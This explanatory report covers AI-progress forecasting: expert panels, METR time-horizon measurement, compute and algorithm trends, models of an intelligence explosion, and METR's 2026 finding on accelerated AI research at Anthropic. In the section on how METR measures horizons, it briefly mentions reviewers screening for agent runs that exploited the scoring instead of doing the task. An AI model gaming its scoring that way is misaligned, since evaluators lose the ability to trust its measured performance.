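Panelists also write down their reasons, and those with low forecasts often mention obstacles that better AI would not remove by itself. On tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, for example, many doubted that AI-discovered treatments would help much soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep deaths high. Some thought that company valuations and data-centre construction were a bubble. Others noted that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the pandemic had changed global life satisfaction much.

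People with high forecasts put more weight on what AI could change. Several thought it could reduce poverty, and therefore deaths in the places where these diseases kill the most people. Others expected AI agents to let companies greatly raise revenue without hiring. On cybercrime, people with high forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who have to deal with old systems and human error.

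The sceptics' reasons for expecting small gains in health and happiness could hold even if AI itself improves very fast. A panelist's low forecast for deaths averted or life satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that they expect slow AI progress.

### How steady is the progress behind the median?

The time-horizon questions are a better test, because they measure capability and have a known trend. In April 2026 the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months, which is roughly the historical pace. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030. Eight hours is only about one and a quarter doublings from 3.4, so the two forecasts together imply that the doubling time lengthens to around three years. The superforecasters' date of 2028 implies a much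 smaller slowdown.

Experts may expect a slowdown, perhaps because investment falls or longer tasks turn out to be harder. But the difference could also come from the wording, since experts gave a level for a given year in one question and the year in which AI reaches a given level in the other. The AI Impacts survey showed how much such a change in wording can matter. In either case, the experts didn't get the 2030 date by extending the trend, much less by assuming that it would accelerate.

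The panel may still see some chance of an acceleration, since medians don't show minority probabilities such as the experts' 35% on the top two levels of the importance scale. METR and the institute asked forecasters directly how likely an acceleration is in the pilot study mentioned earlier, where AI specialists gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. According to METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the question was about a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined by the growth of effective compute. For instance, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. Despite this definition, METR found signs in the written reasons that some participants had understood the question differently.

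## Extending measured trends in computing power, test scores and the tasks agents complete

A trend forecast takes four steps. The forecaster chooses something measurable that rises as AI improves, fits a growth rate to its past values, picks a threshold that stands for the capability in question, and calculates when the trend will reach it. If the measure has a constant doubling time d, the time left is

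T = d × log₂(threshold / current value)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to reach the threshold. If the current value is wrong by a factor of two, the forecast is wrong by one doubling time, however far away the threshold is. An error in the doubling time, d, matters more for distant thresholds, because the formula multiplies d by the number of doublings.

### Training computation and better algorithms

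Algorithms have improved about as fast as training computation, which has grown four- to sixfold a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year. Multiplying the two growth rates implies that effective compute grows 24- to 36-fold a year. Algorithms contribute at least half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

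The share due to algorithms may be larger. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their training computation were typically too high. If outsiders overestimate the computation behind recent models, they also underestimate how much algorithms contributed, since the models reached the same capability with less computation than outsiders assumed.

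Training computation alone is therefore a poor guide to capability. Effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, is better in principle, but analysts have to infer the algorithmic part from test results, and there is no obvious threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their model originally took its threshold from METR's time horizons, so a forecast that seems to be based on computation may depend on those time horizons.

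### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark, or standard test, is useful only for a while. Very weak models all score about 0% and very strong ones about 100%, so the test can't distinguish between them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, benchmarks tend to reach this ceiling within one to three years. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues, which models the score of model m on benchmark b as

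score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s_b (C_m − D_b)))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and s_b is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The analysts fit these values to all the known scores. They can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect the benchmarks.

The scores are in arbitrary units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% interval of about three points either side. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

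If the faster trend continues, the best model will score about 226 at the end of 2030. That is an increase of 64 points, roughly three times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The index has no level that corresponds to human ability, so nobody knows what a model with that score could do. The index is much better for detecting a change of pace than for estimating when AI will reach human level.

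Any acceleration may be limited to some fields. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared seven possible shapes for the trend, from a straight line to an exponential, and found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which makes it easier to train models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

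METR's time horizon uses a unit that people understand, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete a task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The suite that METR used until November 2026 had 228 tasks, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used a value supplied by an expert instead.

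These professionals get the same instructions as the AI and have little other knowledge of the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and a program scores the results. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. METR then fits a curve for each model:

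ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the task's length. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 15 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of three hours if β is 0.6 and nearly six hours if β is 1.

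The slope of the fitted curve is hard to estimate. METR (2026) notes that the fit is very sensitive to how models perform on very easy tasks and tends to make the curve too flat, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increase the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

On tasks as long as its 50% horizon, a model succeeds about half the time on average, but its success rate varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

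Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line, which relates difficulty to the logarithm of task length, with a flexible curve and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth since GPT-4, which had a horizon of four minutes, was probably easier than it looks on the chart. Above 30 minutes the curve is close to METR's straight line, but few tasks are long enough to test it in the range that matters for forecasts.

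### How fast horizons are growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR (2026) changed its task suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, which lowered its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The choice of tasks and models can therefore change the estimated doubling time by nearly a fifth.

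Errors in the human times seem to matter less for the growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about those times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had hired better people for the harder tasks. If so, METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows.

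Measurement becomes harder as models improve. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements of horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Timing longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. Four attempts at a task that takes a working month would need 668 hours, and some of the attempts might fail.

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America. The open-ended tasks pose a different problem because people have to judge the results. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing new AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That is progress, but you can't calculate a doubling time from these ratings. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

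### From three hours to a month of work

The 80% horizon that METR published in May 2026 was just over three hours. It was for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings between them is

log₂(167 / 3) ≈ 5.8

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, this takes 23 months, and it reaches one work-month in March 2028. If it doubles every seven months, this takes 41 months, until September 2029. METR's estimate of a doubling every 89 days gives September 2027. These rates come mostly from horizons measured at a 50% success rate, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

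Naam cites a newer but less reliable starting point, an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, converted from scores on Epoch's index. A work-month is 2.6 doublings from there, so the horizon would reach it in July 2027 if it doubles every four months, or in March 2028 if it doubles every seven. But to grow from three hours to 26.7 by September, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks. That is so much faster than any measured rate that the converted estimate probably isn't comparable with METR's direct measurement.

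The threshold is also uncertain. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had thought this would need an 80% horizon of three years, but lowered the figure to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. The same trend reaches the lower figure 1.6 doublings sooner, or about six months at the four-month rate. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether any finite horizon would correspond to this milestone.

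They now prefer to extend coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimates that it is 2 today and thinks the milestone requires about 20. If the excess over 1 doubles every five months, it grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, which puts the milestone in May 2028. This threshold is easier to interpret, but the current uplift is much less certain. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to spring 2029.

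### Whether task length carries over to messy work

A month-long task on METR's chart has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Most jobs involve other people and background knowledge, and success in them is harder to define. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

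Horizons also differ between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. That gap is five to seven doublings, so computer operation would be about two years behind if horizons doubled every four months. Horizons for self-driving grew by only 0.6 doublings a year, and at that pace 5.8 doublings would take almost a decade.

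The gap in everyday research work is large too. Naam's ratios imply that the 80% horizon on real tasks was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Starting from 12 minutes in September 2026, the horizon would have to double 9.7 times to reach a work-month. That would happen around the end of 2029 if it doubles every four months, or in spring 2032 if it doubles every seven.

These dates would still be too early if real-work horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons. Naam argues that they do, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, but four months is a short time to establish a growth rate. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of the tasks of every length are impossible, no AI can reach an 80% success rate at any length. The growth of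 Naam's estimates will therefore be more informative than their level, once there are more months of data.

### What happens if the doubling time changes

All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant, which METR's method does not establish. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using the models' release dates, and that the exponential growth is simply what appears when METR plots the horizons against those dates.

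Suppose instead that each doubling takes k times as long as the one before. If the first takes d months, then n doublings take

T = d × (1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

The table applies this to an 80% horizon of three hours in April 2026.

| Doubling time | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 7 months | September 2029 | October 2031 |
| 4 months, then 10% longer each time | October 2028 | February 2031 |
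| Constant at 4 months | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 4 months, then 10% shorter each time | October 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 months, then 20% shorter each time | July 2027 | October 2027 |

A small change in k makes a modest difference to the first date and a large difference to the second. AI needs 28 months to get from a work-month to a work-year if each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, but only three months if each takes 20% less time. When k is below 1, even an infinite number of doublings takes only d / (1 − k) months, so in the last row the horizon becomes infinite in December 2027. The pattern would presumably break before then, but a forecaster who uses this formula with a k below 1 has already assumed an explosive outcome.

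A value below 1 is reasonable because someone who can plan a one-year project, notice mistakes and correct them can probably manage a two-year project with much the same skills, so later doublings may need less improvement than earlier ones. An AI that could do everything people can do might have no finite horizon. Lifland and colleagues consider the need to choose this value a major weakness of the method, because people strongly disagree about how far growth will exceed an exponential, and their forecasts differ enormously as a result.

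The existing data can't show whether the drop in doubling time from seven months to four or fewer is the start of a steady shortening or a single step caused by reasoning models. The break in Epoch's index in September 2024 fits a single step, in which case a constant four months is the better assumption. Some of the recent speed may be temporary, because companies have expanded reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets, and they can't do so for much longer once it is a large part.

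METR fits an exponential because, for models released up to March 2025, it matched the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a fixed date. That test included hardly any of the recent fast period. METR does not fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

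### What could slow the trend before 2030

Bengio and colleagues name data and energy as possible bottlenecks. Money and chips could also run short. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, but training computation that grows fivefold a year becomes 625 times as large in four years. If, hypothetically, a training run cost $500 million today and the price of computation halved every two years, a run four years from now would cost about $78 billion at that growth rate.

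The LEAP experts' median forecast implies that the power capacity of large data centres will grow by about 17% a year until 2030, far more slowly than training computation has grown. To keep training computation growing fivefold, companies would need much more efficient chips, longer training runs, or a larger share of all capacity for a single model. The last of these is a temporary source of growth because a share cannot rise above 100%.

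Training data is another limit. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for human text, since models can learn from their own attempts, but it works best where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. A shortage of good training data could therefore slow progress on work that needs judgement while agents continue to complete longer coding tasks.

A shortage of computation would slow the trend less if algorithms kept improving. Suppose training computation had only doubled each year from April 2026 instead of growing fivefold, while algorithmic efficiency still rose sixfold a year. Effective compute would grow 12-fold a year instead of 30-fold, which is 73% of the previous pace on a logarithmic scale. If the relationship between horizons and effective compute stayed the same, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from four months to about five and a half, and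 the projected date for a one-work-month horizon would move from March to December 2028.

But Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers also need computation to test new algorithms. If efficiency gains slowed in the same proportion as growth in training computation, the doubling time would be more than nine months and agents would reach tasks of one work-month in October 2030. They could reach them earlier if AI did enough of the research to make up for the shortage of computation.

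## How AI that does AI research could speed up progress

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop. A better model does more of the AI research, and the extra research produces better algorithms. With those algorithms, a company can train a more capable model or run more copies of the old one on the same chips. Either one adds research effort, and the loop starts again. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years.

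Such a loop doesn't have to accelerate. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress speeds up only if research effort grows faster than the work each gain requires.

### Doublings that get shorter or longer

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, bases its analysis of the loop on the returns to research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The paper holds the number of chips fixed, so all progress comes from software, meaning algorithms, training data and everything else except hardware.

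In one example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double software efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes four papers, twice as many as the first doubling, they need two months again, and the pace stays the same. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

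The general rule follows from the definition of r. If C is cumulative research effort and S is software efficiency, both starting at 1, then

S = Cʳ

To double S, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Once AI does all the research, effort per month is proportional to S, so it is twice as high as during the previous doubling. The time for each doubling therefore changes by the factor

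k = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, k is below 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Here k is calculated from r, whereas projections of time horizons have to assume a similar factor. If software and time horizons doubled together, horizon doublings that each took 10% less time than the last would correspond to an r of about 1.18, and doublings that each took 10% more time would correspond to an r of about 0.88.

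The table assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 3 doublings (8-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 17 months | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 9 months | 13 months |

These cases would be hard to tell apart at first. With r at 1.2, the first three doublings take only a month or so less than with r at 1, and measurement noise could easily hide that. After ten doublings, the difference is more than a year, and the case with r at 0.7 is nearly 16 years behind.

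At r = 1.2, an infinite number of doublings would take about 37 months. The model breaks down before then, because software can't become infinitely efficient on a fixed number of chips, and r has to fall as software approaches its limits. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Davidson and Houlden assume that these limits are between six and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can do all AI research. Six orders of magnitude is about 20 doublings, which would take 33 months if r stayed at 1.2. They guess that, once that AI exists, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

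Progress could also be very fast for a while with r below 1, because the arrival of automated researchers would greatly increase research effort. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has been doubling about every six months, and that AI researchers equivalent to millions of excellent human ones might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month and r was 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become 32 times as efficient in about ten months, without any new chips. Effective compute has recently grown 24- to 36-fold a year, so software progress could match today's pace for most of a year even if each doubling took longer than the last.

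### How well anyone knows r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Neither rate is easy to measure. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for several fields of AI and found plausible values both above and below 1. They consider the available measures of research effort and progress very imperfect.

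*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates with a new one based on the cost of running AI models. The table mixes different kinds of statistical ranges.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
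| Running AI models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess, Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Tadepalli's own estimate shows how heavily these numbers depend on their inputs. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year, to measure the growth of research effort. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates of growth that range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. The lowest alone would make r about 0.1, and the highest would make it about 1.4. The sixfold annual gain in training efficiency that Ho, Denain and colleagues found would make it about 2.1.

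Staff numbers are also a poor measure of effort, because researchers had far more computing power each year. Some of the progress attributed to people in these estimates came from the extra chips, which a loop running on a fixed number of chips would not have. Forethought accounts for this by lowering its best guess to between 0.5 and 2. That range includes values at which the loop would soon fizzle out and values at which it would explode, so historical data can't settle which to expect.

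### Why computing power could be the bottleneck

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers learn what works by training and testing models, which takes computing power. A million automated researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand human researchers use might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists often describe this kind of bottleneck with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

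F = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here F is research output, K is computing power for experiments and L is research labour. The weight a is the percentage by which output rises when computing power rises by 1% from the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. At σ = 0, neither can replace the other.

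With equal weights and σ = 0.5, the function becomes

F = 2KL / (K + L)

Suppose computing power (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so output is also 1. With ten times as much labour and the same computing power, output rises to 1.8. With a thousand times as much labour, it is just under 2, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2.

Under such a ceiling, progress would speed up at first and then slow down, even if r is high. Once research output per month stops growing, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, or 1.78 times as long at r = 1.2.

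The ceiling depends heavily on σ. With equal weights, it is twice the original output at σ = 0.5, 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more. Lowering the weight on computing power from a half to a quarter raises the ceiling at σ = 0.5 to four times the original output.

Using equal weights assumes that a lack of labour and a lack of computing power hold a company back about equally. That can't be true at every company size, since a company with today's data centres and only one researcher could surely more than double its output by hiring. Computing power has grown faster than staff, so labour may now be the scarcer of the two. If so, the ceiling is higher than in the simple example.

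### Getting more out of each experiment

Forethought replies that researchers can run more experiments on the same number of chips as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, researchers can run twice as many experiments with such models. In the CES function, K then grows along with L, and the ceiling rises as software improves.

Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. Automated researchers could check experiments for bugs before running them, choose the most promising ones and stop each as soon as the result was clear. They could concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as improving the prompts and tools used with an existing model.

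This reply is weak because some improvements work only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate is one of those Tadepalli pools, attribute a gain of about 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023 to the innovations they cover. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If this is right, small experiments would miss many of the most important improvements, and researchers without more computing power would have fewer left to find. Epoch AI also thinks some earlier analyses used estimates of software progress that were too low, which made an explosion look less likely than it should have.

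*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from data on four AI companies. Its baseline estimate is above 1, so labour could replace computing power without running into a ceiling. With a different specification, labour and computing power hardly replace each other, so adding labour alone would run into a ceiling. Four companies are too few to show which result is right. An experiment that cut the computing power of randomly chosen research teams and measured how much less they discovered would be more informative.

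Time and coordination could also slow the loop. The longest training runs take months, but Forethought points out that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten them. For example, with a 30-fold gain, it could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for improving the model. Companies don't usually do this today, but they would have a strong reason to if a model became outdated within weeks.

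Coordination may be harder to fix. Standard growth models assume that every doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because only so many useful research tasks can proceed at the same time. It still concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion, though perhaps a later one.

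### Adding the rest of the economy

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model many fields of research that help one another. For instance, better AI software might help engineers design better chips, which would make more software research possible. They add a second feedback loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

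In a hypothetical example where r is 0.8 for software, the software loop alone would fizzle out. But if each doubling of software efficiency also led to better chips that added 0.3 doublings of computing power, research effort would grow by 1.3 doublings each time. The combined strength would be 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04, just above the threshold of 1. Feedback loops can therefore produce an explosion together even if none could alone.

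Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. A singularity is the point at which the model's growth becomes infinite, so the result is best read as very fast growth before the model fails. They found that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

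The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which is a strong assumption, and its six years begin at that point. Two people who accept the simulation could still make very different forecasts for 2035 if one expects full automation in 2028 and the other expects it in 2040.

### Doing more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli considers what happens while people still do part of the research. The usual definition of r assumes that enough weak researchers can replace one strong researcher. This is doubtful, since no number of first-year students would add up to a leading scientist. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, similarly finds that AI's effect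 on any field depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of the bottlenecks. Tadepalli's newer model adds conditions on how fast capability and efficiency must improve.

The tasks in Tadepalli's model are hard to substitute for one another, so progress slows down if some of them lag behind. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and does them in unlimited quantity, total research output can rise by at most

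(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily research tasks can substitute for one another, not how easily labour can substitute for computing power in experiments. At the model's baseline of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about six times the original output when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. The ceiling rises so steeply partly because people move to the tasks AI can't do.

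Efficiency alone isn't enough for an explosion, because the remaining human tasks eventually hold everything up. Capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed amount of AI labour then has to cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires both of these ratios to be above 1:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R

capability returns = (b × s × g_H) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The growth rates are g_E for efficiency, g_R for research effort and g_H for METR's 50% time horizon. The share of horizon growth that comes from software is s, and b describes how quickly tasks become rarer as their length increases. At the baseline value of b, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still have to do.

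Baseline efficiency returns are 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52), and capability returns are 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, only the efficiency ratio fell short. Uncertainty about efficiency growth matters more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

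Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be the biggest bottleneck, and this makes an explosion look more likely. Two other simplifications probably make it look less likely. The model treats research judgement better than any human's only as greater efficiency, and it assumes that AI never takes over every task.

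Another weakness of the capability estimate is that its distribution of task lengths comes from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which METR chose to test AI agents and not to represent AI research. If real research has many more long tasks, b is too high. At the lowest value of b that Tadepalli considers, the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold. They drop below 1 if research tasks also can't substitute for one another at all. The conclusion that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck is therefore fairly robust within the model, but in reality experiments could still be a tighter bottleneck.

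The two conditions also describe what happens in the long run, not when the acceleration would become noticeable. A forecaster therefore can't use them to predict a date without knowing how much AI already speeds up research.

### Software first, chips later

Software is the fastest of the possible feedback loops. A company can run a better algorithm on its existing chips within days, or within months if it has to train a new model. AI could also help design better chips, but a new design usually takes more than a year to reach data centres in large numbers. Expanding chip production is slower still, because a new factory takes several years to build and equip. AI might shorten these times, especially for design work, but construction and manufacturing would remain physical processes.

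If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes four months, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in 25 months. A chip factory whose construction began at the start of that period might not have produced any chips by then. If r is 0.7, software efficiency doubles only four times in the first 26 months, and the fifth doubling takes another 13 months. New chip designs would then arrive in time to make a substantial difference, and new factories could keep progress going after the software loop slowed.

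More chips would also ease the shortage of computing power for experiments. Forethought expects hardware to keep improving when AI takes over AI research, so an intelligence explosion is more likely than an analysis with a fixed number of chips suggests. The explosion could still take years longer if it depends on more chips being made.

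## What was measured inside AI companies in 2026, and how forecasts moved

For most of 2026, outsiders could estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research only from surveys and whatever the companies chose to publish. METR published a much more direct estimate on 5 November 2026, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Within a week, forecasters who had expected AI to take over AI research in late 2028 or later had moved their forecasts to 2027.

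### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on training computation, staff numbers, AI use and test scores, including the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

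The estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and covers only well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed growth speeding up by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Taken at face value, this means Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier rate.

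The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with an otherwise unchanged pace. Once the unreleased models are included, that explanation no longer fits. This matters for forecasts because a single jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while a faster pace brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

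METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR confidently rules out faster growth in training computation as an explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

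### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

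The published part is also quite uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate is 1.4-fold when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration since then look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the lower figure misleading. The published data don't show which explanation is right.

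In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research substantially, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version.

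METR's estimate and Anthropic's are not independent, since both use Anthropic's data. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*) and investors may like fast progress. However, the August wording made the speed-up sound smaller than the private document did, which one would not expect from a company exaggerating for investors.

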